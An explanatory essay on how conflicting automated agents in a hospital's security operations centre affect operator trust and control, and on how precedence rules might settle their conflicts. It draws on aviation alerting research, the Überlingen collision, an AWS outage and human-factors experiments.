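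Kuchar (1998), in *White Paper on Multiple Independent Alerting Systems*, describes an apparent conflict between two systems that warn pilots when they are close to the ground. The newer system is designed to warn earlier, so nothing is wrong if it sounds while the older one stays silent, and pilots learn this in training. The disagreement becomes a real problem if the older system sounds first, perhaps because of an error in the terrain database, since the crew then has reason to doubt both systems. Kuchar was particularly worried about one system raising its hazard level while the other lowers it. Commands can also contradict each other, as when one system tells the crew to climb and the other tells them to descend.

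Kuchar plots such cases on a diagram. One axis might show the time left before impact and the other the distance to the obstacle. Each system has a threshold on one axis, and the two thresholds divide the diagram into four regions: neither system gives an alert, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. The designer can then check whether the two regions where the outputs differ are intended.

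Whether the hospital's endpoint agent and availability agent disagree depends only on the probability of an attack. They disagree when it lies between their two thresholds, and the hospital could work out that range months before any attack.

Song and Kuchar (2003) turned the diagram into a general method in *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*. They call it dissonance when alerting systems give conflicting information, and they identify two main causes. The first is a difference in logic, such as different thresholds, and a designer can calculate exactly where it produces dissonance. The second is sensor error, for which they estimate a probability.

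A simplified calculation shows how the second cause works. Suppose the hospital gives both agents the same threshold of 0.5, but each estimates the probability of an attack with some error. If each independently has a chance q of estimating above the threshold, they land on opposite sides with probability 2q(1 − q). That is about one time in ten when the evidence is clear and q is 0.95, and one time in two when the case is borderline and q is 0.5. Identical rules therefore remove the first cause but not the second, which is worst in borderline cases, where the operator most needs help.

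Not all dissonance is dangerous. *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. II. Avoidance and mitigation* (Song and Kuchar, 2003) uses backward reachability analysis to find the dangerous states, starting from the disaster and working backwards to every state of dissonance that could lead to it. The designer can then change the thresholds or the way people control the process. *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* (Song, 2002), a doctoral thesis, applied the approach to the collision-avoidance system that airliners already carried and a proposed system for managing conflicts earlier. The analysis produced conditions that the new system's manoeuvres would have to meet to avoid dissonance with the old one.

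For the hospital, the disaster might be ransomware reaching the backup server. Suppose it could get there from the laboratory server in ten minutes, but the operator on call at 02:00 takes fifteen minutes to respond. Any disagreement between the agents while that route is open is dangerous, because the damage can happen before anyone settles it. The hospital could lower the availability agent's threshold whenever the route is open, or have either agent close the route as soon as they disagree. Closing it doesn't immediately affect the wards.

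The method only partly applies here. An aircraft's next positions follow from its speed and direction, but an attacker can choose a new route or move faster than expected. Working backwards is therefore more reliable for the hospital's own connections than for the attacker's timing.

### An outdated plan at Amazon

Programs that have the same goal and follow the same rules can also take conflicting actions. A well-documented case is a failure at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025, which involved ordinary automation maintaining a service, not AI agents defending one from an attack.

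The service was DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services rely on. Computers find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), one program regularly wrote new plans listing which addresses to use. Three identical copies of a second program, called the Enactor, applied the plans. The copies ran independently so that if one failed, the others could continue.

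On the night of 19 October, the following happened:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in place, began applying it, and was unusually delayed.
2. Meanwhile the planning program produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The second Enactor began deleting plans much older than its own.
4. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check had been correct when it ran but was now out of date.
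5. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and all the addresses for the service's main regional name disappeared.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so people had to fix it by hand. New connections to DynamoDB failed for almost three hours in the affected region, and problems in dependent services continued until the following afternoon.

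Each step was reasonable given what the program had last checked. The system would have stopped this sequence if it had accepted a plan only when it was newer than the one in place at the moment of replacement, or if the clean-up had refused to delete a plan in use. A check at the start of a slow task is not enough if another program can change the facts before the task ends.

The same thing could happen in an incident response. Suppose the recovery agent confirms at 02:10 that the midnight backup is clean, then waits for storage to become free. At 02:20 the forensic agent finds that the attacker was already inside at 23:00. If the recovery agent starts the restore at 02:30 without another check, it will put the attacker's program back on the server.

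A later stage of the outage looked a lot like false containment. Some new machines went into service before receiving their network settings, so they failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. Automation removed them, returned them when the next check succeeded, and removed them again. The extra work overloaded the health-check system, which led to the removal of more capacity. Engineers eventually turned off this automatic response, and AWS said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer, a system that distributes traffic among machines, could remove in such a case. A SOC could similarly limit how many computers its agents isolate in ten minutes, counted across all agents.

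### Bots that mostly weren't fighting

Detecting too many conflicts is also a problem. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) studied how often Wikipedia's bots, programs that make routine edits, undid each other's work during the encyclopedia's first ten years. In the English edition, bots undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, while human editors undid each other's edits about three times on average. The study described some of the exchanges between bots as fights that continued for years.

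In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined the same kind of edits in context and found that the great majority were routine work, and some were closer to cooperation. For example, when an editor renames a Wikipedia article, a bot updates the redirect pages that send readers to it from alternative titles. If another editor later changes the name back, a second bot restores the redirects' earlier text. A mechanical count would record this as the second bot undoing the first bot's edit, but both bots were correctly following decisions that people had made.

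Incident response involves many reversals. For example, the endpoint agent may isolate a server at 02:05 and the recovery agent may reconnect it at 06:00, after cleaning it. A detector that reports every reversal would alert the operator even when the response had succeeded. The log needs to show why each agent acted and what had changed in between, and the isolation command should state from the start that isolation ends once someone has confirmed the server is clean.

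Mobile networks provide some evidence that a more selective approach can work. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (2026) adds a step between detecting a conflict and resolving it. In simulation, the method intervened 30 per cent less often than a fixed-priority rule and still improved the performance measures involved.

### What a check before execution needs to know

To compare proposals before anyone carries them out, a check needs them in a common form. The hospital's original disagreement shows what that form has to contain:

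| | Endpoint agent | Availability agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Isolate a computer | Disable an account |
| Target | Laboratory server | Account rewriting the files |
| Predicted effect | Spread stops; test results stop | Rewriting stops; test results continue |
| Time of evidence | 02:01 | 02:03 |
| How to undo it | Reconnect the server | Re-enable the account |

The action has to be typed, meaning the agent picks it from a fixed list instead of describing it in its own words. A program can't reliably compare "secure the server" with another action, because the phrase could mean isolating the server, shutting it down or changing its passwords. The target has to be specified just as exactly, since one agent may refer to a machine by its name and another by its network address.

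Yet a check that looked only at actions and targets would find no conflict here, because one agent proposes isolating a computer and the other proposes disabling an account. The conflict is over something the availability agent would leave alone, so it shows up only in the predicted effects, where one proposal stops the test results and the other depends on their continuing. A policy gate, which is a check outside the agents that allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action, would also miss the conflict if it considered proposals one at a time, as the sample policy for Orange's platform does.

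Predicting effects is the most difficult part. An agent's own prediction may be wrong, or an attacker may have influenced it. Some O-RAN researchers instead test each proposed action on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network. Cinemre and colleagues object that testing every action this way can take too long, and that the results are only as accurate as the copy. A hospital could start with a list of which services depend on which machines and accounts. The list would show that isolating the server stops the test results, but not that the logs would fill the backup storage.

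The time stamp should record when the agent read its evidence as well as when it sent the proposal. Just before execution, the check can compare the time of reading with the latest changes to the target, and send the proposal back if something relevant has changed since then. As the Amazon case shows, no other agent should be able to make a change between this comparison and the action.

Undoing an action needs the same precaution. Suppose the endpoint agent isolates the server and the forensic agent then blocks one of its connections for a different reason. Undoing the isolation by restoring all the old network settings would also remove that block. An undo command should therefore reverse only the change made by the action it is undoing, and only if that change is still in place. Some actions, such as the restore that would erase the server's memory, cannot be undone. The check should hold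 the restore until the forensic agent has its copy or someone with authority decides to go ahead without one.

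## What does disagreement between agents do to an operator's trust and control?

Holding the restore until somebody decides helps only if the operator can decide well at 02:00, when four agents are proposing different responses. Disagreement can affect the operator's trust, calibration and control, which should be considered separately because a change that improves one can damage another.

Trust is the operator's willingness to rely on an agent. Calibration is how closely that reliance matches the agent's reliability. An operator who accepts everything from an agent that is wrong a third of the time trusts it too much. Control is the ability to understand what is happening, change it and stop it in time. An operator can rightly trust the recovery agent and still have no control over it if the restore finishes before the operator has logged in.

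Trust also varies with the task. In the 2026 SANS AI Survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63 per cent reported significant shortcomings when AI detects or responds to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026). Respondents were comfortable letting AI classify threats but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real, which is the judgement containment depends on.

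### How one unreliable aid affects the others

Psychologists have studied how a person responds when one of several automated aids is unreliable. Under component-specific trust, the person relies less on the unreliable aid and keeps using the good ones. Under system-wide trust, the person also relies less on the good ones.

In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Keller and Rice (2009) had 36 people monitor two gauges during a simulated drone flight while also doing a tracking task. Each gauge had its own aid, and the two aids differed in reliability. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the later journal version, in which the aids were 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable and participants could accept or ignore their advice. People seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one overall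 impression of the system rather than judge each aid separately.

If one aid is 100 per cent reliable and another is 75 per cent reliable, a person who averages the two will treat both as 87.5 per cent reliable. That person will then check the perfect aid too much and the faulty one too little.

With only two gauges, the faulty aid made up half the system, which might have exaggerated the effect. Geels, Rice and colleagues (2011), in *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*, therefore used four gauges, with aids that were either 70 or 100 per cent reliable. Giving people information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but they still largely trusted the aids as a single system, judging by how often they agreed with each one. Rice and colleagues also describe a test with eight gauges and one faulty aid, in which the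 effect persisted and was stronger when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed failures. In a SOC, an endpoint agent that keeps isolating healthy computers might therefore reduce operators' trust in the other agents more than one that occasionally misses an attack.

The effect appears even when people imagine a failure. Rice and colleagues asked 94 people to picture a flight. About half, chosen at random, read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, and the rest read about an uneventful flight. The first group reported less trust in the plane's other automated devices, including the autopilot and the seats' video screens. A second survey, in which some of the 120 participants read about a rental car with a faulty fuel light, found the same pattern. What people say about an imagined flight may not match what they would do, but *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency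 Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026) found the effect in behaviour too. Participants monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid, and they trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable.

### Giving each component its own voice

If people treat separate aids as one, making the aids easier to tell apart might help. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) tested this with 82 students and a simulated smart home. The students could set the lights in four rooms themselves or leave them to the automation. In one group, a single voice assistant reported on all four rooms, and in the other, each room had its own assistant with a different name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 rounds, but for the next 48 the living-room lights worked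 only 60 per cent of the time.

On a scale from 0 to 100, trust in the living-room lights fell from 47 to 21 with one voice and from 45 to 24 with four. With four voices, trust in the other rooms barely changed. That fits the idea that separate voices limit the loss of trust to the faulty component.

The results for the group with one voice are harder to interpret, because its trust in the three working rooms rose from about 46 to about 65. Lopez and colleagues treat this as a form of system-wide trust, since a fault in one room changed opinions of the others. But those rooms worked perfectly throughout, so higher trust in them was better calibrated. They acknowledge this interpretation but prefer their own. The number of voices had no significant effect on how people's use of the automation changed. The experiment gives a SOC some reason to keep its agents clearly distinct, but little reason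 to expect operators to behave differently as a result.

Lopez and colleagues also review earlier attempts to produce component-specific trust, most of which failed. In one, four drones with different colours, wing shapes and sizes produced as much system-wide trust as four similar drones. Studies that ran over several days were among the few to find component-specific trust. This is mildly encouraging for SOCs, where an analyst may work with the same agents for months.

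None of these experiments had one aid contradict another. Each aid monitored its own gauge, drone or room, and people learned which was faulty by seeing it fail. When the hospital's endpoint agent and availability agent conflict, the operator may never learn which was right. Perhaps neither was wrong, and they conflicted because their thresholds differ. An operator who doesn't know this could easily conclude that one agent is broken and start doubting both.

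### What a second opinion does

Experiments on second opinions come closer to a real conflict. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 people online to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw the same AI model's verdicts, 15 of which were right. Three of the four groups also saw another person's judgement of each review. These second opinions agreed with the AI about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

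The second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was wrong or right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer to decide when the second opinions often disagreed with the AI.

The coefficients in Lu and colleagues' statistical model allow a rough estimate of how often a typical person follows the AI on a typical review. When the AI was right, people followed it about 87 per cent of the time without a second opinion, and about 67 per cent when someone who usually agreed with the AI disagreed on that review. When the AI was wrong, the figures were about 79 and 55 per cent. The disagreement made a correct decision 20 percentage points less likely when the AI was right and 24 points more likely when it was wrong. On these figures, a disagreeing opinion improves decisions only if the AI is wrong in at least 45 per cent of the disagreements. A poor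 second agent could make the hospital's operator decide worse, even though the operator is free to ignore it.

A second experiment, with 516 people, used the same human judgements but told some participants that the judgements came from another AI model. The label made no significant difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, participants were less accurate than people who had no second opinion.

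In a third experiment with 336 people, some could press a button to request a second opinion. Having the button made people rely less on both wrong and right advice, as in the earlier results. But people who used it at least once, and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, followed wrong advice less often than similar people without the button, and didn't reject right advice more often. This suggests letting the operator ask for another agent's view instead of always showing it. Depending on this during an attack would be risky, because an operator who doesn't know that the agents disagree has less reason to ask.

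Unlike judging a film review, deciding whether to isolate the hospital's server may have no single correct answer, and the incident may get worse while someone thinks about it.

People can learn which adviser deserves their trust, but they seem to need feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI adviser. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right adviser persuaded them 67 per cent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the wrong adviser persuaded them 48 per cent of the time and the right one 38 per cent. SOC analysts often work without such feedback, since an attack dismissed as harmless may stay hidden for months. A hospital that wants its operators to trust each agent as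 much as it deserves would have to review the agents' past disagreements and tell the operators which agent turned out to be right.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which security staff receive conflicting advice from several AI agents, though one may exist. Even for a single system, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that few studies have examined how trust signals affect analysts' decisions.

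The nearest field evidence is about conflicts between an AI companion and human analysts, which Banstola and colleagues studied at a university SOC. They compared the companion's draft with the report the analyst filed, using a similarity score on which a report written from scratch gets about 50 per cent. The median score was 97.4 per cent when the two reached the same verdict and 96.4 per cent when only one of them was uncertain. It fell to 67.9 per cent when one said malicious and the other benign. Analysts therefore kept most of the companion's text when only one side was uncertain, but when the verdicts were opposed, they tended to discard much of the text along with the conclusion.

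Only seven of the 108 tickets involved such a conflict, so the figure is uncertain. The companion was clearly wrong in one of the seven, and the other six could reasonably have gone either way. Five of those six depended on how much an internet address's clean reputation should count against an alert for malicious activity. An analyst could consider that question directly if someone pointed it out.

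### Analysts told that an email was safe

A SOC could avoid these problems by settling the disagreement without showing it to the operator and giving them one verdict, but the operator may then stop looking. In October 2026, Antipov reported in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre") that analysts who received a "safe" hint from an AI missed three times as many attacks as analysts who received no hint.

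The figure almost certainly comes from Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, because the numbers match. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent in the study. The experiment randomly divided 167 professional analysts into three groups, and each analyst sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdict and reasons for each email, along with a note that its "not malicious" verdicts were 95 per cent correct. (The third group got the emails in the agent's order without knowing that an agent was involved.)

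The agent made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted two for each analyst. One was a malicious email labelled harmless and the other was a harmless email labelled malicious. The results for the first two groups were:

| Type of email and verdict | With the agent's verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly labelled: analyst caught it | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrongly labelled harmless: analyst missed it | 46% | 17% |
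| Harmless, correctly labelled: analyst dismissed it | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrongly labelled malicious: analyst was fooled | 54% | 48% |

The "three times" comes from the second row, where 46 is about 2.7 times 17. This effect is large but applies only to attacks that the agent had wrongly called harmless. Each analyst's queue held five malicious emails, four labeled correctly and one labeled wrongly. Based on the rates in the table, analysts missed an average of about 0.94 of the five with the agent and 0.89 without it, so they missed almost the same number of attacks overall. Analysts with the agent also raised about four fewer false alarms in every 25 emails.

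So the popular version of the finding makes the agent look much worse than it was. But if attackers learned to fool the agent into labelling half the malicious emails "harmless", and the rates stayed the same, analysts with the agent would miss 29 per cent of attacks, compared with about 18 per cent without it. The agent's order also placed the planted "harmless" email among the last 20, which may explain some of the difference between the groups.

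A "malicious" label did not significantly change how often the analysts called an email malicious, and they spent 53 per cent more time on malicious emails than the group without the agent. A "harmless" label made them much more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. A verdict that merges several agents' views is therefore most dangerous when it labels an incident harmless, because the operator may not look for the evidence found by an outvoted agent.

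Bono instead argues that showing analysts the emails an agent judges harmless would take up time for little benefit, because analysts mostly agree with the agent. Microsoft's product already closes these emails without showing them to analysts. This is reasonable for a long queue of mostly harmless emails, but automatic closing would catch none of the attacks that the agent wrongly labels harmless, while analysts who saw the wrong label still caught 54 per cent of them. Catching such errors matters much more during a suspected ransomware attack, when the hospital could lose its backups through one mistake.

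### Losing control without an override

An operator who responds too slowly can lose control even if every agent obeys instructions and the stop button works. If ransomware can reach the backup server in ten minutes and the operator takes fifteen to respond, the operator may decide too late to protect it. Conflicting advice delays the operator further. It can be deadly when people have only seconds to act. Before the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, one crew received opposite instructions from a controller and an onboard warning system.

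Suppose the hospital's four agents all ask for approval at 02:03, and the operator needs three minutes to check each request. The operator opens the fourth at 02:12, when its evidence is nine minutes old. If that request was to isolate the server, the attack has had nine more minutes to spread. The order of approval also matters, because approving the restore first would erase the memory the forensic agent is asking to copy. Each request may look sensible on its own, so the operator can approve all four without choosing an overall plan.

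Operators also have to handle these requests alongside everything else in the queue. Antipov cites a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security professionals, which found that organisations receive nearly 3,000 alerts a day and leave 63 per cent of them unhandled. The exact numbers are somewhat doubtful because Vectra sells detection tools and collected opinions rather than system logs.

The operator also has less control over actions already under way. Stopping a restore halfway may leave the laboratory server with some files from the backup and some from the attacker, which could be worse than finishing the restore or never starting it. By the time the operator sees the conflict, stopping and finishing may both be bad options, even if nobody would start the restore now.

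Finally, the operator may not know what another agent has changed. In two of the tickets that Banstola and colleagues studied, analysts deleted the companion's recommendation because someone or something had already disabled the user's account or blocked the traffic. The companion lacked this information, but the analysts had it, so no harm resulted. At the hospital, the availability agent may have opened a route from the standby server to the wards without the operator knowing. The operator could then approve isolating the laboratory server, believing that this would cut off every path the attacker might use.

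Besides a stop button, which solves none of these problems, the operator needs a shared record of every agent's completed and pending actions and an estimate of how much time remains before the decision no longer matters.

### Three displays for the hospital

The way the hospital shows the conflict affects both calibration and control. Suppose that at 02:04 the evidence points to ransomware, none of the agents objects to disabling the suspicious account, and the main dispute is whether to isolate the server as well. The hospital could show this in three ways:

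| Display | What the operator sees | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One merged verdict | "Ransomware likely. Isolate the server?" | The operator doesn't learn that an agent objected, or why |
| All proposals | Four proposals, each with its reasons | Reading takes too long, and doubt spreads to sound advice |
| Point of difference | "Disable the account: no objections. Isolate the server too? This stops test results. Unresolved: does the attacker have another way in?", followed by the relevant login records | The program that picks out the difference may pick the wrong one |

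The merged verdict is the quickest to read. It also avoids the effect that Lu and colleagues measured, in which a disagreeing opinion makes people less likely to follow correct advice. But the program that merges the proposals has to decide how much the blood tests matter, and the operator approves that judgement without seeing it. If the merged verdict were "maintenance job, no action", Bono's results suggest that the operator would often accept it even when it was wrong.

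Showing all four proposals gives the operator the most information but leaves them to work out that two of the proposals conflict, that the other two differ mainly in timing, and that all the agents accept disabling the account. This takes several minutes of a ten-minute attack. Over many incidents, conflicting advice could also teach the operator to distrust all the agents, though the experiments on system-wide trust did not test this.

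If the display shows where the agents differ, the operator has to judge only what they could not settle. Some indirect evidence supports this approach. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025), 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation from one AI. They were right 65 per cent of the time when shown only the AI's confidence, 71 per cent with a short written reason, 78 per cent when shown what would change the AI's verdict, and 82 per cent when shown the confidence with a reason they could choose to open. The last two did not differ significantly. Showing what would change the verdict is close to showing where agents differ, but it was also the most tiring display and the slowest, at about 21 seconds per alert compared with 18 for confidence alone. The study was small, and its participants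 never saw two agents conflict.

Operators should see original records as evidence wherever possible, not an agent's summary of them. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts were reluctant to use the companion's text, even when it was correct, until it attached screenshots from the systems it had searched. The median similarity between draft and final report then rose from 50 to 96.7 per cent, though only three tickets came before the change, so the size of the increase means little. The analysts' reluctance was still sensible, because the companion could invent a sentence about a search result but not the screenshot.

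This display shows nothing when the agents agree, even if they are all wrong. Tsegai and colleagues also built an agent called AIDA, which escalated 23 of the 26 attacks that all five of their other approaches had missed, so most of those attacks were detectable. When the hospital's agents all agree that the rewriting is harmless, the operator should still see what they searched and which searches came back empty.

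For containment at the hospital, showing the operator where the agents differ looks like the best of the three displays, with the full proposals one click away and a clear deadline for the decision. A merged verdict is easier to defend for sorting reported emails, where there are many decisions and most mistakes do little harm. The evidence for both choices comes from experiments with one adviser or with film reviews, but a hospital could test the displays directly using Bono's method. The hospital would replay past incidents, plant a few wrong proposals, assign each operator a display at random, and count the missed attacks, the false containments and the minutes each decision took.

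## Can a fixed order of precedence settle the conflict?

No matter how clear the display is, the hospital's operator takes fifteen minutes to respond, and the attack could reach the backups in ten. A precedence order can settle the conflict sooner, because the arbiter only has to look up which proposal ranks highest. The order is fixed in advance and sets whose instruction or which hazard comes first.

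The look-up takes a fraction of a second and gives the same answer every time. The hospital can therefore test the ranking on every conflict its staff can think of, and change the answers they dislike before an attack. Doctors and security staff can argue about the value of a blood test in a daytime meeting instead of at 02:00. The wards also know beforehand which services they will lose first, and can prepare. A ranking of agents also doesn't depend on the probabilities the agents report, which are often poorly calibrated.

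All of this assumes that the ranking is clear, which it was not before the Überlingen collision.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were approaching each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Each aircraft also carried a traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which detects other aircraft and, if a collision threatens, commands the crew to climb or descend. The pilots carry out the command themselves.

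The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the main phone lines and the on-screen warning of conflicts. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute:

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
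| 43 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend | Flying level |
| 36 | The pilot begins to descend; TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the crew acknowledges it | Descending |
| 22 | Descending | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | Descending | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear |
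| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb; the descent continues | Descending |

The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

Three seconds after the command to climb, a co-pilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out the contradiction, and the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated the instruction to descend, which seemed to confirm it, and wrongly said the other aircraft was on their right. The controller did not know about either TCAS command. After seeing the Tupolev begin descending, the controller considered the problem solved and turned to a third aircraft.

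The crew's manual supported both choices. One passage described following the controller's instructions, along with keeping a lookout, as the most important way to avoid a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Another prohibited any manoeuvre contrary to a TCAS command. The manual clearly ranked warnings about the ground above TCAS, but had no equally clear rule for a conflict between TCAS and the controller. The procedures of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation rules, left the pilot free to use "best judgement and full authority".

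Much the same conflict had nearly caused a larger disaster in Japan seventeen months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller meant to tell a DC-10 to descend but gave the instruction to a Boeing 747. TCAS commanded the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the 747 kept descending as the controller had instructed, while the DC-10 followed its TCAS command, so both descended. Estimates of how close they came range from 10 to about 135 metres. The 747's last-second manoeuvre injured 100 people, but all 677 people on the two aircraft survived.

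Japanese investigators asked ICAO to give TCAS commands precedence over controllers' instructions, and BFU did the same in October 2002. ICAO changed its rules accordingly in November 2003, according to Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan*.

### Why the TCAS command comes first

The two aircraft's systems coordinate their commands. Over Überlingen the Boeing was about 50 feet lower, so its system commanded a descent and the Tupolev's commanded a climb. This plan depended on both crews following their commands. The controller unknowingly sent the Tupolev down, the same direction the Boeing's system had commanded.

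The controller's information was also older. BFU calculated that the radar screen could not have shown the Boeing's descent until 20 seconds before the collision, 16 seconds after TCAS had commanded it. ICAO already told controllers not to interfere once a pilot had reported a TCAS command, but the controller had to receive that report first. The Boeing's captain was flying alone while the co-pilot returned to his seat, the radio frequency was busy, and the report came 23 seconds after the command.

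Ranking the controller first might not have prevented this collision even if both crews had obeyed the rule. The Tupolev would have descended as the controller instructed. The Boeing's crew had received no new instruction from the controller, so they would have followed TCAS and descended too. The Boeing would have stayed level only if the rule had counted its earlier clearance to fly at 36,000 feet as an instruction that outranked TCAS.

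In 2004, BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS command whether a controller's contrary instruction came before, during or after it, unless obeying would endanger the aircraft. It also recommended that aircraft automatically send TCAS commands to controllers. At the hospital, the operator's shared record of actions could serve the same purpose if the agents received it too.

Changing the rule did not guarantee that crews would follow it. The Swiss Accident Investigation Board's *Final Report no. 2165* describes a near-collision on 10 June 2011 between an Airbus A319 and a small business jet. A controller had entered one altitude in the computer and given another by radio, and none of the five controllers involved noticed. One crew began to follow its TCAS command, then switched to a contrary instruction from the controller. More than a decade later, ACAS II Bulletin's *Near collision over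 Yaizu* (2022) still described following the TCAS command as the most important lesson of the Japanese case. It is easier to make software follow a rule than a frightened crew, provided that a policy gate enforces the rule. A rule written only in an agent's prompt would be much weaker, since language models sometimes fail to follow written policies.

### Ranking hazards instead of advisers

TCAS should outrank the controller because it issues commands only in an emergency. If the hospital ranked its endpoint agent above its availability agent, even a low-confidence alert from the endpoint agent would override a serious warning from the availability agent. Ranking hazards instead of agents avoids this, because an agent's priority then depends on the danger it has found.

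NASA built such a ranking into its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), software for controlling aircraft, including small drones. EVAA grew out of a system that stops fighter jets from flying into the ground. *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, by Hook and Skoog, credits that system with saving nine lives.

In normal flight, an ordinary program steers the aircraft along its route. Separate monitors watch for hazards such as the ground, tall obstacles and forbidden airspace, and each handles only one safety function. The ground monitor, for example, predicts the escape paths still open to the aircraft, compares them with the terrain ahead, and requests control only when it is time to evade. Each request includes a manoeuvre and the consequence of the hazard. A module called the "moral compass" gives control to the monitor whose hazard has the worst consequence.

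The ranking of consequences follows written rules about when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the vehicle. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* classes a collision with another aircraft as loss of life, a collision with the ground as loss of property, and keeping a polite distance from other traffic as only a matter of behaviour. Classing a ground collision as loss of property is reasonable for a small aircraft with nobody on board, but an airliner hitting the ground would belong in a higher class. A ranking written for one system can therefore be badly wrong for another, even when both face the same hazards.

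Hook and Skoog prefer several simple monitors to one complex monitor because simple monitors are easier to check and may be more robust. However, separate monitors can conflict, and NASA began flight tests of such conflicts in May 2017. In the test, one controller followed waypoints, another kept the aircraft out of a no-fly zone, and a third avoided the ground and a 600-foot obstacle. The monitors were not integrated with one another, so the moral compass had to resolve the conflict. For instance, if turning away from the no-fly zone led towards the obstacle, its ranking would favour entering the zone over hitting the obstacle.

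Skoog lists resolving these conflicts among the project's flight-test accomplishments but does not report the number of flights, failures or close calls. The test therefore shows that a ranked arbiter can work on a real aircraft, but not how reliably. NASA planned further flights on a larger aircraft, but the team switched to linked simulators because of the Covid-19 lockdown (*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity*, 2021). The defence company Shield AI (2025) has since reported flight tests of its own multi-monitor system, developed with Skoog's involvement, though a company announcement is weak evidence of performance.

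The revised industry standard for such systems requires a clear priority logic but leaves the ranking to the designer. The logic must always give the switch between controllers one unambiguous choice, according to Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues in *ASTM F3269*. They ask researchers to study arbitration between several monitors in more detail, which suggests that aviation had not solved the general problem either.

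### A precedence order for the hospital

The hospital could rank its hazards like this:

1. immediate danger to a patient;
2. loss of the backups;
3. spread of the attack to other computers;
4. loss of evidence;
5. interruption of other services.

Suppose it is a quiet night and the wards can wait an hour for blood tests. The ranking then produces a sensible plan without anyone having to be woken. The endpoint agent reports that the attack may spread, which ranks third, and the availability agent reports an interrupted service, which ranks fifth, so the hospital isolates the server. Preserving evidence ranks above restoring the service, so the forensic agent copies the memory before the recovery agent starts the restore.

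Now suppose a patient is bleeding in surgery and the surgeons need laboratory results every few minutes. Isolating the server would put that patient in immediate danger. But the ransomware is also spreading towards the computers that monitor intensive care patients, so leaving the server connected would endanger them too. Both proposals now involve the top hazard, so the ranking does not settle which one to follow.

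The hospital could add a rule that certain danger comes before possible danger. That rule would protect the patient in surgery even if waiting would probably harm twenty others. The hospital could instead multiply the number of patients at risk by the probability of harm, but then it would be comparing expected losses instead of following a fixed ranking.

A strict ranking can also go wrong without a tie, because it considers a lower-ranked hazard only when the options are equal on every higher-ranked one. Suppose isolating the server carries a 0.1 per cent chance of endangering a patient, while leaving it connected carries no immediate danger to patients but a 90 per cent chance of losing every backup. Under a strict ranking, the hospital would leave the server connected because isolating it carries the greater risk to patients. If the hospital instead ignored dangers below a threshold of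 1 per cent, it would isolate the server, but a small change in the estimate, from 0.9 to 1.1 per cent, could then reverse the decision.

During the surgery, it may be best to let only the test results through, but a ranking can select that compromise only if one of the agents proposes it. Skoog's design for EVAA's second phase includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres, sorted by consequence. Hospital agents could similarly report which actions they cannot accept, and the arbiter could look for an action that none of them rules out before overruling any of them.

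### Rules that contradict each other

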